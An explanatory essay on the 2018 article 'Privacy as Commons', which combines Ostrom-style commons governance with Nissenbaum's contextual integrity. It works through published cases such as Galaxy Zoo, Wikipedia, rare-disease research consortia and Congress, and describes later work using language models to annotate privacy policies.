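# Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg's "Privacy as Commons" (2018)

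## The argument that privacy is a form of commons governance

"Privacy as Commons" (*Journal of Information Policy*, volume 8, 2018, pages 116–166) is an article by Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo, Brett Frischmann and Katherine Strandburg about the rules by which groups handle information about their members. Sanfilippo is an information scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Frischmann and Strandburg are law professors at Villanova University and New York University respectively. They claim that researchers can study privacy as a form of governance. Wherever personal information moves between people, there are rules about where it may go and what the recipient may do with it, and people make, enforce or evade those rules. The article takes its definition of privacy from Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology. ItLooks at fourteen published case studies using tools from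 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who worked for much of her career on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems.

Cambridge University Press reprinted the article in March 2021, lightly revised and retitled *Privacy and Knowledge Commons*, as the first chapter of *Governing Privacy in Knowledge Commons*, which the same three people edited. This account follows the 2021 version. In the 2018 abstract, the authors described their analysis as "constrained by existing literature" and promised to discuss "potential implications for policy-makers". The 2021 abstract omits both phrases, though in the chapter's closing pages the authors still hope that comparing many cases will yield design principles for policy-makers.

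The idea came out of earlier case research on how communities share knowledge. According to *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance*, a 2019 conference paper, researchers routinely encountered privacy concerns in the first few dozen cases, often where the community was not pooling personal information.

Sanfilippo and colleagues think it is a mistake to equate privacy with withholding information or a commons with open access, though many readers do and so find the title contradictory. Complete secrecy is rare. Patients tell physicians about their symptoms and job applicants tell employers about past work, but they care where the information goes afterwards. People who pool knowledge in a commons usually restrict who may join and what members may take away.

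### From fisheries to personal information

Commons governance is the shared management of a resource by a community under its own rules. In an earlier paper, Frischmann, Strandburg and the law professor Michael Madison identified its distinguishing feature as "institutionalized sharing of resources among members of a community". A commons doesn't have to be open to everyone, so a village pasture closed to outsiders counts as one, as does a database that only accredited researchers may open. The term describes how a resource is managed rather than what the resource is, so a lake could be a commons if a village shared it under its own rules, but not if a company owned it outright.

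Ostrom's early work dealt with common-pool resources, such as fish stocks. One person's use depletes them, and keeping others out is difficult but possible. Each fisher gains by taking more, but if every fisher does so the stock collapses, which is the "tragedy of the commons". Ostrom collected cases in which communities had avoided this by making their own rules, and drew general design principles from those cases.

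Ostrom and her colleagues devised the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework to compare such cases. An analyst starts from three inputs: the characteristics of the resource, the attributes of the community, and the rules-in-use, meaning the rules people follow in practice. In a fishery, the characteristics of the resource include how fast the fish breed and how far they roam. The attributes of the community include who fishes, in what boats, and who is related to whom. The rules-in-use may differ a good deal from the rules on paper. For example, everyone may ignore a legally required closed season but follow an unwritten custom about whose turn it is at the best spot.

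All three feed into an action arena, a recurring situation in which members of the community deal with one another, such as the morning's division of fishing spots. Over many mornings a pattern emerges, for example in catches, quarrels and cheating, and the analyst judges it against some set of criteria. The pattern also changes the inputs for the next season. The fish stock may shrink, a family may give up fishing, and the village may alter the rota.

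Researchers have to judge how broadly to define an action arena. The inputs have to stay stable across a number of situations, and the outcomes have to show some regularity. "Fishing" is too broad to have a pattern, and a single quarrel is too narrow. An arena can also be a place where people make rules, such as the meeting at which the village changes its rota. Arenas of this kind matter a great deal for privacy.

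In 2014, Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg adapted the IAD framework to information, science, creative works and data as the Governing Knowledge Commons (GKC) framework. It had to be adapted because knowledge, unlike fish, isn't used up when someone uses it. The problem is therefore more often getting people to produce and share knowledge than preventing its overuse. Fish stocks also exist before anyone fishes them, whereas communities often create the knowledge they use and then build on it to produce more. Sanfilippo and colleagues give this loop as their reason for studying communities rather than individual users.

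Personal information is one kind of knowledge resource. Use does not deplete it, but its flow can harm the information subject, the person it is about. The authors reason that if nothing constrains the flow, people will withhold what they can and be harmed by the flow of the rest. Rules they trust make them more willing to share and reduce the harm when they do. Restricting flow can therefore increase the amount of information that flows. The authors present this as an expectation. It is plausible, but it depends on people knowing about the rules and trusting them.

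An older view is that privacy is itself a public good. Mir (2021), in *Designing for the Privacy Commons*, cites Priscilla Regan, who argued that one person is unlikely to have privacy unless everyone has a similar level of it, and Joshua Fairfield and Christoph Engel, who want the law to help groups protect their privacy together. Sanfilippo and colleagues instead treat personal information as the shared resource and privacy as the way people govern it. The two views are still closely related, since Fairfield and Engel also hope institutions can help. In an extract on The Living Library, they point to experiments in which people cooperate more than standard economics predicts, and in which communication, framing and sanctions help them do so.

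### Contextual integrity

In her 2009 book *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy is the flow of personal information that follows the norms of its social context. A context is a social setting, such as healthcare or education, with its own activities, roles, norms and purposes. An informational norm specifies the actors (the sender, recipient and subject of the information), the attributes (the type of information) and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass, such as confidentiality or the subject's permission).

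Sanfilippo and colleagues count four parameters, including the context. Others count five, treating the context as the setting and listing sender, recipient and subject separately. In *Position*, a paper on how computer scientists apply contextual integrity to language models, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) warn that a description that omits any of the five is inconclusive.

On this account, no type of information is private in itself. People share facts about their health freely in some settings, while in others a remark about a colleague may be confidential. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, defend this point in relation to artificial intelligence. If software can infer sensitive facts from innocuous data, protections based only on the category of data are weakened, and a theory that also considers the actors and purposes is better able to address the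 problem. Photographing a stranger on a train may be lawful, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu remark, but it may still violate the stranger's privacy.

For a new information practice Nissenbaum proposes a test in three steps:

1. Find out whether the practice breaks an established norm of its context, and which one. If it does, it counts as a violation on its face.
2. Consider what the practice does to general moral and political values, such as autonomy and freedom.
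3. Consider whether the practice serves the purposes of the context itself. If it does, the old norm may be out of date, and the presumption against the practice can fall.

The test starts with a presumption in favor of established norms, and anyone who wants to depart from them has to justify doing so.

### A medical record in both frameworks

Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, gives the example of patients who expect their physicians to keep medical information confidential but accept that a specialist may see it when needed. They would be dismayed to learn that a physician had sold it to a marketing company.

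The sale fails every step of the test. It breaks the norm because it changes both who receives the information and the condition under which it flows. A company that knows someone's diagnosis can exploit that person's fears, which reduces their autonomy. Patients who expect a sale will also tell their physicians less, which leads to worse medical care.

The case is harder if the physician sends the record to a disease register, a pool of records that researchers at several hospitals maintain and use. This also breaks a norm if patients expected only the specialist to see their records. But research serves the purposes of medicine, and if the register protects its patients well, the third step may support sharing the record.

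An analyst who works with the GKC framework would describe much the same facts in other words.

| Contextual integrity | GKC framework | In the register |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Resource characteristics | Diagnoses and test results, which researchers can copy without using them up |
| Actors | Community members and their roles | Physicians who contribute, researchers who use, patients as information subjects |
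| Transmission principle | Rules-in-use | Access for approved research only, in confidence |
| Context | Background environment | Healthcare, with its laws and professional ethics |
| Purposes of the context | Goals of the community | Better treatment of the disease |

The match is close, which Sanfilippo and colleagues find surprising because the two schemes have quite different purposes. It is inexact in places, however, because rules-in-use cover more than transmission. For example, a rule about who may receive patient records does not determine whether a researcher who already has them may use them to develop a commercial test or try to identify the patients.

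The second row of the table also obscures a difficulty. The patients are actors in Nissenbaum's scheme simply because the information is about them, but whether they are members of the community that runs the register depends on how the hospitals set it up.

Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg consider this the most important difference between Nissenbaum's contextual integrity and the GKC framework: Nissenbaum pictures individuals taking part in a broad social context, while the GKC framework treats them as members of a particular community, with the broad context in the background. They concede that the line is blurred, since one could treat all teachers as a community or apply contextual integrity to a single clinic. Still, the difference affects what the analyst looks for. In the 2018 wording, as Mir quotes it, members of a community also produce, or at least co-produce, the rules they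 live under. The reprint omits that clause, but the idea is present throughout.

### Who makes the norms

The first of the article's two proposed additions to privacy research follows from this. Nissenbaum tests norms against values, but her theory largely leaves out how the norms arose and who made them. Sanfilippo and colleagues want to investigate who wrote the rule, who had a say in it, who enforces it, and whether anyone obeys it.

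The criticism is mostly fair. Mir points out that for Nissenbaum legitimate norms come from a shared social understanding of what a context is for, and the third step of the test allows them to change. But calling a norm socially constructed doesn't establish who took part in making it.

Nissenbaum's 2011 essay illustrates why it might be worth knowing who makes the rules. It mainly criticizes the practice of posting a privacy policy online and treating the user's click as consent. Defenders of the practice can reply that consent works well enough in surgery, where patients hardly understand the risks either. Nissenbaum answers that surgical consent works because it is backed by long training, certification, oversight by other physicians and professional codes, while online consent has no such backing. This is already an argument about institutions, and a student of commons governance would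 go on to ask who writes the professional code and whether patients have any part in it.

Nissenbaum distrusts procedure when it consists of one person consenting to terms that a company has drawn up. Sanfilippo and colleagues are interested in the collective process by which a group arrives at its terms, and one can value that process while distrusting the kind of consent Nissenbaum criticizes.

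Attention to rules-in-use also makes a study more accurate. The register's protocol may require a committee to approve every request for data, while in practice researchers email files to colleagues they trust. Someone who read only the protocol would report a norm that nobody follows. Ostrom and Sue Crawford also developed a way to sort rules-in-use by how binding they are, which "Privacy as Commons" applies to its cases.

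Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg expect the approach to help most where contexts overlap. In one of their examples, parents exchange advice about local health services on a platform such as BabyCenter. The parents have their own understanding of what information may leave the group, the platform imposes its own structure, and society has broader expectations about health and the protection of children. When these norms conflict, checking an information flow against the norms of a single context gives no clear answer. In such cases, they write, a focus on governance "may provide the only practical way forward".

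That is a strong statement, even with the "may". People who disagree about values can sometimes agree on a fair way to decide, and then governance does offer a way out. But they can also disagree about who should take part in deciding. The children whom the parents discuss, for example, have an obvious interest in the matter but aren't members of the group.

### A common set of questions

"Privacy as Commons" also offers a method, a list of about thirty entries for researchers to work through in every case. What counts as an appropriate flow varies so much from place to place that researchers can learn little about the next case from even a good case study. Ostrom could derive design principles because she and her colleagues had described many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems in the same terms. Sanfilippo and colleagues want a similar set of comparable cases for privacy.

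The list has four parts. The background environment includes the legal and cultural setting and the wider domains to which the community belongs. Under attributes, the researcher records what the community pools, who its members are, what they are trying to achieve, and what counts as personal information in this arena. Governance covers formal law, informal norms, sanctions, the technology that structures decisions, and how the community picks its decision-makers. The last part covers benefits, costs and risks, including those that fall on people outside the community.

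A researcher who used a fixed list of sensitive data, such as names, diagnoses and addresses, would miss some of what communities treat as personal. Sanfilippo and colleagues found that communities also restrict the circulation of opinions and half-formed ideas, because members will not speak freely if their words are passed on. Privacy in this sense can belong to a group as well as to a person.

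Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg admit that working through the list for even one community takes time and that general conclusions need many cases from many researchers. They add that their method needs its own knowledge commons to succeed.

### Three questions about legitimacy

Earlier versions of the list did not explicitly address legitimacy. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg added it, and it is the part of the framework that bears most directly on privacy. They use "procedural legitimacy" to mean, roughly, that the people a rule affects accept how it was made, or have reason to. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who tied legitimacy to decisions in which everyone potentially affected can take part. They then ask three separate questions, which the disease register can illustrate.

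One level concerns whether members accept how the community makes its rules. A physician who contributes records but has no vote on who may use them might not. Most earlier GKC studies concentrated on this level.

*Do the rules adequately account for the outsiders they affect?* If only researchers and physicians belong to the register, the patients are outsiders to a pool of their own records. Their relatives are outsiders too, although a patient's hereditary disease also reveals something about them. External law only sometimes protects these people.

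*Do rules imposed from outside reflect what the members want?* Researchers and patients might both want the register to keep details that follow-up treatment depends on, while a legislature requires it to delete them. The community has then done nothing wrong by its own standards, and the complaint is against the legislature.

All three apply to any knowledge commons, but Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg expect them to matter more for privacy because the person the information describes may not belong to the community that holds it. The people harmed by a bad rule in a fishery are mostly the people who fish there, whereas a patient can appear in a register for years without knowing that it exists.

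Interviews can establish whether members accept a procedure, but not whether the rules take adequate account of patients. That judgment requires a standard of adequacy. The IAD and GKC frameworks each include a step at which the analyst evaluates outcomes, but neither supplies the standard, so it has to come from elsewhere. Researchers studying fisheries and forests often assumed that the aim was sustainable use. Those studying knowledge commons have generally asked whether a community achieves its own goals, while acknowledging that those goals may conflict with the interests of society at large.

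Sanfilippo and colleagues offer a framework that describes how people govern personal information, but they acknowledge that "more is needed to resolve contested normative issues about privacy". A register could consult every researcher and patient and still adopt a bad rule, and a ministry could adopt a good one without consulting anybody. This is one reason they want to combine the GKC framework with contextual integrity, whose test does include moral and political values. They describe even that combination as a step towards an answer.

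## How the authors re-read published cases, shown on Galaxy Zoo and Wikipedia

To try out their idea, Sanfilippo and colleagues asked new questions about communities that other researchers had already studied. A case qualified if someone had analysed it with the IAD or GKC framework, and if it involved personal information as well as the impersonal knowledge the community existed to share. Many of the cases came from two edited volumes on knowledge commons, published in 2014 and 2017, and the rest from the Ostrom Workshop's Digital Library of the Commons. Frischmann and Strandburg had edited both volumes with Madison, so many of the original studies follow an earlier version of the paper's list of questions.

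However, privacy was not the main subject of those studies. The authors compared several accounts of each case but acknowledge that they can only use what earlier observers wrote down.

They chose fourteen cases:

- **Online projects open to anyone:** Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers classify galaxies, and a group of "online creation communities" that includes Wikipedia.
- **Medicine and biology:** biobanks, the Rare Disease Clinical Research Network, the Oncofertility Consortium (on fertility after cancer), the Patient Innovation Project, the Sentinel Initiative (on drug safety), the Open Neuroscience Movement, biomedical data commons, and genome commons.
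- **Everything else:** archives of indigenous knowledge, early aviation clubs, nineteenth-century American newspaper editors, and the United States Congress.

Eight of the fourteen cases are medical or biological. Some are broader than others. The case on online creation communities, for example, covers four separate websites, while the one on the Oncofertility Consortium covers a single network.

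### Sorting the rules and the worries behind them

The authors used two tools to code what they found. One is Crawford and Ostrom's 1995 institutional grammar, which sorts statements about conduct into strategies, norms and rules according to their parts. A strategy states who does what, and when, where or how. A norm adds a word such as "must", "may" or "should". A rule also adds a penalty for anyone who disobeys.

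The article's tables contain examples of strategies, norms and rules. "Users that see value become knowledge contributors" is a strategy, because it only describes what people do. "Participation should be anonymous in crowd-sourced commons" is a norm, because it contains a "should" but no penalty. The requirement that participants have the right to share any material they contribute is a rule, because the community will remove them if they break it.

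The distinction indicates how much privacy protection a person can count on. If anonymity is only a norm, someone who reveals a fellow contributor's identity may face disapproval but nothing worse.

The coding does not follow the grammar strictly, however. The authors list "Decisions are made by those who provide the commons platform" as a rule, although it includes no penalty. They list "Contributions are valuable when justified with references, expertise, or experience" as a norm, although it contains no instruction. They report no test of whether a second coder would sort the statements the same way. It is safer to treat the tables as an informed reading of the cases than as a measurement.

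The other tool is law professor Daniel Solove's 2006 taxonomy, which divides sixteen kinds of privacy concern into four groups.

| Group | Kinds of concern |
|---|---|
| Collection | Interrogation; surveillance |
| Processing | Aggregation (combining scattered facts about a person); identification (linking data to a particular person); insecurity; secondary use (using data for a new purpose without consent); exclusion (keeping people from knowing or influencing what others hold on them) |
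| Dissemination | Breach of confidentiality; disclosure; exposure; increased accessibility; blackmail; appropriation (using someone's identity for one's own ends); distortion (spreading false or misleading information about someone) |
| Invasion | Intrusion; decisional interference (meddling in people's private choices) |

The authors use the grammar to classify the form of a rule and Solove's taxonomy to classify the worry behind it. For instance, they treat the norm of anonymous participation as a response to worries about dissemination.

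### Three origins for the rules

After coding the cases, Sanfilippo and colleagues grouped them by the source of their rules on personal information. In the public-driven pattern, rules emerge over time from participation with no fixed boundary. In the member-driven pattern, they emerge from democratic processes within a bounded membership. In the imposed pattern, they come from a powerful subset of participants, such as the leadership or the owner of a platform.

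The authors classify Galaxy Zoo and the online creation communities as public-driven, the biomedical data commons and genome commons as imposed, and the other ten cases as member-driven.

"Privacy as Commons" doesn't claim that its patterns are exhaustive or that each case fits only one. Anyone may classify galaxies in Galaxy Zoo, but only members take part in some of its decisions, and the authors note that the platform's provider makes decisions there too. "Public-driven" therefore means roughly that a large and shifting crowd shapes what people do in practice, within limits that somebody else has set, not that the public votes on the rules.

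### Galaxy Zoo

Two astronomers at the University of Oxford, Kevin Schawinski and Chris Lintott, launched Galaxy Zoo with colleagues in 2007. They had images of about 900,000 galaxies to sort by shape, and software of the time couldn't do it reliably. Schawinski had sorted 50,000 by hand in a week. As Madison (2014) describes in *Commons at the Intersection of Peer Production, Citizen Science, and Big Data*, they put the images online and asked the public to help. Volunteers registered under a username or pseudonym and practised on fifteen sample galaxies, and those who classified at least eight correctly could continue. In the first year about 150,000 people submitted more than 50 million classifications.

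Galaxy Zoo produces personal information, even though pictures of galaxies aren't personal information. The platform records what each volunteer does, volunteers sometimes talk about themselves on the forum, and lists of contributors connect names to the work.

The astronomers wanted to credit the volunteers and first asked journals to name all of them as authors, but the journals refused. The papers instead acknowledge the volunteers and link to an online image that shows their names. When people noticed that their names were missing, the organisers corrected the list. Some volunteers who made larger contributions became co-authors. A Dutch volunteer, Hanny van Arkel, discovered an unusual object that is now known as Hanny's Voorwerp.

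Madison sees the crediting of volunteers as a sign that the astronomers regarded them as collaborators, and thinks that this sense of belonging to science explains much of the project's success. Sanfilippo and colleagues look at the same practice as a flow of personal information. The project asks volunteers for "the name you'd like to be known by (not necessarily your username)". In Nissenbaum's terms, the transmission principle is that a name may pass from the volunteer to a paper's readers in whatever form the volunteer chooses. A volunteer can therefore take credit under one name and argue on the forum under another. This helps explain how Sanfilippo and colleagues can write that the project identifies its participants personally and also list anonymity among its norms.

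Volunteers also worried that other people might identify them from their forum comments or from the lists of contributors. The authors suggest that the volunteers may have been alert to this risk because they were used to finding meaning in large data sets.

Madison's study of Galaxy Zoo covers three kinds of shared resource: the images, the time and expertise of the people involved, and the resulting data and papers. "Privacy as Commons" adds a fourth, information about the volunteers, and shows that the project has conventions for handling it.

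The re-reading is weaker on commercial use. According to "Privacy as Commons", the Astrophysical Research Consortium organises Galaxy Zoo and keeps an archive of papers that others may not use commercially. The consortium reserves the right to grant exceptions, for example for commercial teaching materials, but contributors are "extremely opposed" to such uses. The written rule therefore allows exceptions that the rules-in-use forbid. The authors argue that these exceptions threaten the whole project because people contribute less when it violates their expectations.

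Madison describes the facts differently. The consortium manages the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which supplied the images. Its restriction covers the survey's data but not the papers, which researchers post freely online. Galaxy Zoo then attached a non-commercial licence to its own classification data. Madison found no evidence that anyone had formally told the volunteers about the consortium's restriction, and reports that it caused no difficulty.

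"Privacy as Commons" bases its claim about opposition on a separate study of volunteers' motives. It is plausible that unpaid volunteers would resent seeing the results of their work sold. But the study is mainly evidence about what volunteers would accept, and Madison records no actual dispute.

The two accounts also differ on enforcement. "Privacy as Commons" cites Galaxy Zoo as a community that enforces its ban on commercial use by social exclusion, whereas Madison found no formal or informal disciplinary mechanism. Software discards classifications that differ greatly from the rest, and the forum's moderators rarely have to intervene. If Madison is right, the ban is a norm rather than a rule in Crawford and Ostrom's sense.

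The ban also probably has little to do with privacy. The authors count such bans as evidence of concern about secondary use, one of Solove's privacy concerns. But they also write that the bans in Galaxy Zoo and Wikipedia reflect the participants' intention to produce something for the public. A volunteer who objects when a publisher sells galaxy classifications is objecting to the use of their work, and the publisher need not know anything about the volunteer.

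### Wikipedia

The online creation communities in the sample are Wikipedia, the photo-sharing site Flickr, the instruction site wikiHow, and Openesf, a collaboration site connected with the European Social Forum. They handle personal information differently. Flickr gives individuals some control over who sees what they post. On Openesf, access varies by project, but more identifying information about contributors is public.

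Wikipedia keeps a public log of edits and of the debates about them. Editors can take part anonymously or under a pseudonym, so anyone can see what an account has done without knowing whose account it is. According to Sanfilippo and colleagues, many editors conceal their offline identities because the log is public.

Other editors reveal who they are because it helps them in an argument. In a dispute over an article about a heart drug, for instance, an editor might mention being a cardiologist. In the grammar this is a strategy, since nobody requires or punishes it. The authors describe it as a work-around, a way for individuals to get round a constraint on the whole community.

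Whether that description is right depends on the purpose of the anonymity norm. An editor who volunteers their own profession hasn't broken a norm meant to protect editors from exposure by others. But if the norm is meant to make arguments count the same whoever makes them, the cardiologist has undermined it and may also pressure other editors to produce credentials. The authors mention that masking protects contributors, which favours the first reading, but don't discuss the second.

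They also state that "Wikipedia is not to be used for commercial purposes", which is wrong. Wikipedia publishes its text under a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which lets anyone reuse it, including for profit, if they credit the source and release any adaptation on the same terms.

"Privacy as Commons" cites earlier research on online communities by Mayo Fuster Morell for the claim. The mistake also affects the analysis, because the paper uses Wikipedia as an example of a community with formal rules against commercialisation, backed by penalties such as exclusion and cease-and-desist orders. Wikipedia and Galaxy Zoo, the two best-known public-driven communities in the sample, in fact take opposite positions on commercial reuse, which leaves Galaxy Zoo as the only public-driven community the paper names as having such a ban.

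Madison's study could have served as a warning, because it contrasts Galaxy Zoo's non-commercial licence with Wikipedia's, which keeps contributions available to later users "on open terms". However, the study doesn't discuss commercial reuse of Wikipedia.

When a paper works from earlier studies, a mistake can enter in the original research or in the retelling, and a reader of the comparison can't tell which. This slip is easy to catch because a licence is a public document. The GKC framework is most useful for claims about rules-in-use, such as how editors treat someone who reveals a colleague's name, but those claims are much harder to check without going back to the community.

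### What the public-driven cases have in common

Sanfilippo and colleagues conclude that privacy concerns in the public-driven communities centre on dissemination. They find five of Solove's seven kinds of dissemination there: disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, appropriation and distortion. They don't find blackmail or breach of confidentiality. The absence of breach of confidentiality makes sense, because people on an open website seldom confide in one another.

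They also find that strategies and norms do more than enforceable rules to govern how people use the shared knowledge and the records of who made it. They attribute this to the difficulty of enforcing rules in such communities. When anyone can join a site under any name, it is hard to punish people because they can return under a new one. Galaxy Zoo supports this conclusion, and Madison's account of the case supports it more strongly than theirs does, because Madison found almost no discipline.

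The finding about dissemination is less well supported because it rests on two cases, both projects whose purpose is to publish. People who contribute to a public encyclopedia have presumably accepted that the site will collect what they write, so it isn't surprising that they worry more about where information about them ends up.

### From case studies to privacy policies

In *GKC‐CI*, Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe (2022) later merged the grammar and contextual integrity into a single framework, partly to help designers of privacy technology take account of social norms and governance. Other researchers have since used the framework to label the text of privacy policies.

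The scheme has eight labels. Four come from contextual integrity: sender, recipient, subject and attribute. The other four replace the transmission principle with parts of the institutional grammar. Chanenson, Pickering and Apthorpe (2023), in *Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations*, illustrate them with a sentence in which a company tells users it may share their information with other companies.

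| Label | What it marks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on | "we" |
| Recipient | Who receives it | "companies that aggregate it" |
| Subject | Whom it is about | "you" |
| Attribute | What type of information it is | "information" |
| Aim | The action or its goal | Providing reports to the company's partners |
| Condition | When, where or how | "If you consent" |
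| Modality | Permission, obligation or hedging | "may" |
| Consequence | A penalty or benefit | None |

This labelling exposes vagueness. In the example, the attribute is just "information", which doesn't specify what kind. The "may" is also ambiguous, because the company could be claiming permission to share data or avoiding saying whether it does.

Labelling policies by hand is slow. Two research assistants took a semester to label sixteen, and an earlier project paid crowdworkers about $200 to label 48 excerpts with the simpler contextual integrity scheme. Chanenson and colleagues therefore trained language models to do the labelling. They turned the hand-labelled policies into 21,588 training examples and 9,252 test examples. Each example contained one sentence and one label, and the model had to return the words that matched the label or indicate that there were none.

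They tested 50 trained models. The best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, exactly matched the human annotators' answers in 90.65 percent of the tests. Models given only instructions and a few examples, including GPT-4, scored below 20 percent. The trained model labels a policy in about a minute, for $0.23 to $0.44. Two experts who reviewed a 5 percent sample of the training data agreed with 90.57 percent of the human labels, so the model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

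Requiring an exact match was strict, since 19 of the 37 wrong answers that the researchers examined meant the same as the human label. But the test was lenient in other ways. Many examples asked for a label that the sentence didn't contain, and these were easier. A version of the model with less training got 89 percent of them right, compared with 75 percent of the examples where the sentence did contain the label. The researchers also split the examples at random, so the test sentences came from the same sixteen policies as the training sentences. The score may be lower on policies from other companies.

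The model is particularly weak at identifying consequences. The assistants marked only 42 in all sixteen policies, compared with more than 1,600 conditions, so the model had few examples to learn from. They found none in Facebook's 2022 policy and two in that of *The New York Times*, while the model marked 17 in Facebook's 2019 policy and 20 in the newspaper's. The wording had changed between those years, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model applies this label too freely. This matters because a penalty distinguishes a rule from a norm.

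Chanenson and colleagues later labelled 456 policies, far more than anyone had labelled by hand for research on contextual integrity. Policies from popular websites had an average of 412 labelled items and those from obscure websites had 130, but the number per sentence did not differ significantly. Popular sites give more detail mainly by writing longer policies, though results like these describe only the written rules.

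The accuracy figures come from models available in 2023 and 2024. Language models have improved considerably since then, and a current one might not need special training for the task. In related work, *LADFA* (2026) uses language models to analyze the flow of personal data that privacy policies describe. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) turns policies into a searchable graph of company practices. It uses a different set of terms, the Data Privacy Vocabulary, so its results are not directly comparable with the 90.65 percent figure.

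## Cases governed by members and cases governed from above

The other twelve cases in "Privacy as Commons" mostly involve more sensitive information than Galaxy Zoo or Wikipedia, and more formal control over it. Four of them give a fair idea of the range: three member-driven cases (a medical research network, a website for patients' inventions and the United States Congress) and one imposed case, the shared databases of genetics.

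### The Rare Disease Clinical Research Network

In the United States, a disease is considered rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people. These patients live far apart, so a single hospital seldom sees enough of them for a useful study. In 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, began funding consortia of hospitals that pool their patients' data. *The Rare Disease Clinical Research Network as a Nested Commons* (Strandburg, Frischmann and Cui, 2014) studies the consortium for urea cycle disorders, in which ammonia builds up in the blood. *The North American Mitochondrial Disease Consortium* (Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison, 2017) studies a sister consortium for diseases that disrupt the energy supply of the body's cells. Frischmann and Strandburg therefore knew this case at first hand when they co-wrote "Privacy as Commons" with Sanfilippo.

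By October 2015 the mitochondrial consortium had enrolled 844 patients at 17 sites, with their consent, and was collecting their medical histories, family histories and test results. Each hospital has immediate access only to its own patients' data. A researcher needs approval from both the consortium's data committee and an ethics board to see another hospital's data. Patients' contact details are handled separately. The Rare Diseases Clinical Research Network explains in a brochure about urea cycle disorders that patients who want to hear about studies fill in a secure form, which goes to the network's data centre and not directly to the researchers.

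The network is less closed to companies than Sanfilippo and colleagues suggest when they describe it as open among researchers and closed to outsiders, especially for-profit ones. The urea cycle consortium uses its patient data to help drug companies select and recruit trial participants, and charges them for it. Because the companies are buying help, the records may never leave the consortium, but a patient might still object to this use of them. An analyst who asked only where the information went would miss this use, which is a reason to study rules-in-use as well as transmission principles.

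Researchers make most of the rules, within conditions the NIH sets for funding. Some earlier consortia consisted entirely of physicians and researchers, and people complained that they paid too little attention to patients' interests. The NIH then required consortia to include patient representatives as governing members in order to receive funding. Sanfilippo and colleagues describe this change in "Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance," the concluding chapter of their 2021 book, and add that consent is not the same as participation. A patient who signs a consent form can only accept or refuse the terms, while a representative can try to change them.

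In the mitochondrial consortium, the head of the main patients' foundation sits on the executive committee, and the foundation pays the project manager's salary. Few patient groups could match this, since the foundation has a staff of 20 and a budget of $3.4 million. Patients whose charity is smaller, or who disagree with their charity, probably have less influence.

The sites fall well short of the protocol. It calls for yearly follow-up visits, but by October 2015 they had completed only a quarter of those scheduled, and nearly half the sites had sent no tissue samples. Strandburg and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of money and staff. The consortium pays a site $50 for enrolling a patient, $200 for entering enough data to confirm a diagnosis and $50 for each follow-up, and many participants said that this didn't cover the work. One described doctors entering data themselves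 at nine in the evening. Anyone re-reading such a case for privacy could mistake overwork for reluctance to share.

### The Patient Innovation Project

Patient Innovation is a non-profit website, launched in February 2014, where patients and unpaid carers describe things they have devised to cope with illness. They posted more than 700 of these in the first three years. One winner of its annual award, the engineer Tal Golesworthy, has Marfan syndrome, which weakens the aorta. He designed an external support for his own.

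It is hard to describe such an invention without revealing an illness, which isn't always the writer's. The site's founders interviewed a parent who had found that sea salt in the bath eased the sting of a daughter's rare skin disease. A parent who posted this under a real name would also reveal the child's diagnosis. *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance* states that personal information in this project always concerns members. That seems to overlook the people carers write about, who may have no say in the matter.

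The main US law on medical privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not patients who talk about themselves. Sanfilippo and colleagues note that the project was designed to fall outside HIPAA. The founders set their own rules. They considered authenticating contributors but allowed anonymous posts to avoid deterring anyone. They forbid posts about drugs or anything else that people ingest, and a medical professional checks every post before it appears. They accept money only from research grants and donations, because they think members would trust a commercially funded site less.

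None of these rules came from a vote of the members, but Sanfilippo and colleagues call the case member-driven because subgroups develop their own norms about sharing. They report that some subgroups pass data to drug companies in the hope of faster treatments, and they count this as a way around legal and platform protections.

The evidence for that work-around is thin. "Privacy as Commons" doesn't identify the legal protections, and it has already explained that HIPAA does not apply. It also places the links with drug companies outside the scope of the project, where the platform's rules presumably don't apply. In their account of the first three years, the founders mention drug companies that run online trials, and PatientsLikeMe, a for-profit site that gathers patients' data for research. They describe no subgroup of their own members that supplied a drug company. Such subgroups may well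 exist, but patients who talk to a company about their own illness aren't obviously evading a rule.

### Congress

Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg's *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014) presents a study of Congress by the law professor Brigham Daniels as a test of their framework far from the usual settings of a commons. Members of Congress pool knowledge to make laws, with help from staff, lobbyists and outside experts. The personal information is these people's opinions and dealings, such as which compromise a senator floated or who suggested a clause.

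Most of the fourteen communities have clear rules about who takes part. "Privacy as Commons" singles out Congress as an exception. Lawmakers know which experts and advocates are helping them, but the public often does not, and norms and tactics keep the boundary vague. Sanfilippo and colleagues connect this to decisional interference, Solove's category for meddling in people's private choices. The category fits awkwardly because a lawmaker's decision about a bill is hardly a private choice.

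There is a better argument for the norm that debates should stay inside the group. People give more useful criticism when they don't expect to read it in a newspaper, and a lawmaker can try out a compromise before having to defend it. But voters can't assess a lobbyist's influence on a law if they don't know the lobbyist was involved. "Privacy as Commons" accepts that this privacy works "sometimes for better and sometimes for worse from a social perspective".

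Congress also writes the disclosure laws that apply to it, so its members can comply with every transparency requirement and still reveal little. This leaves out voters, who can remove a representative but can't easily judge conduct they never see. Of the revised framework's three questions about legitimacy, the one about outsiders matters most here, and the affected outsiders include almost everyone in the country.

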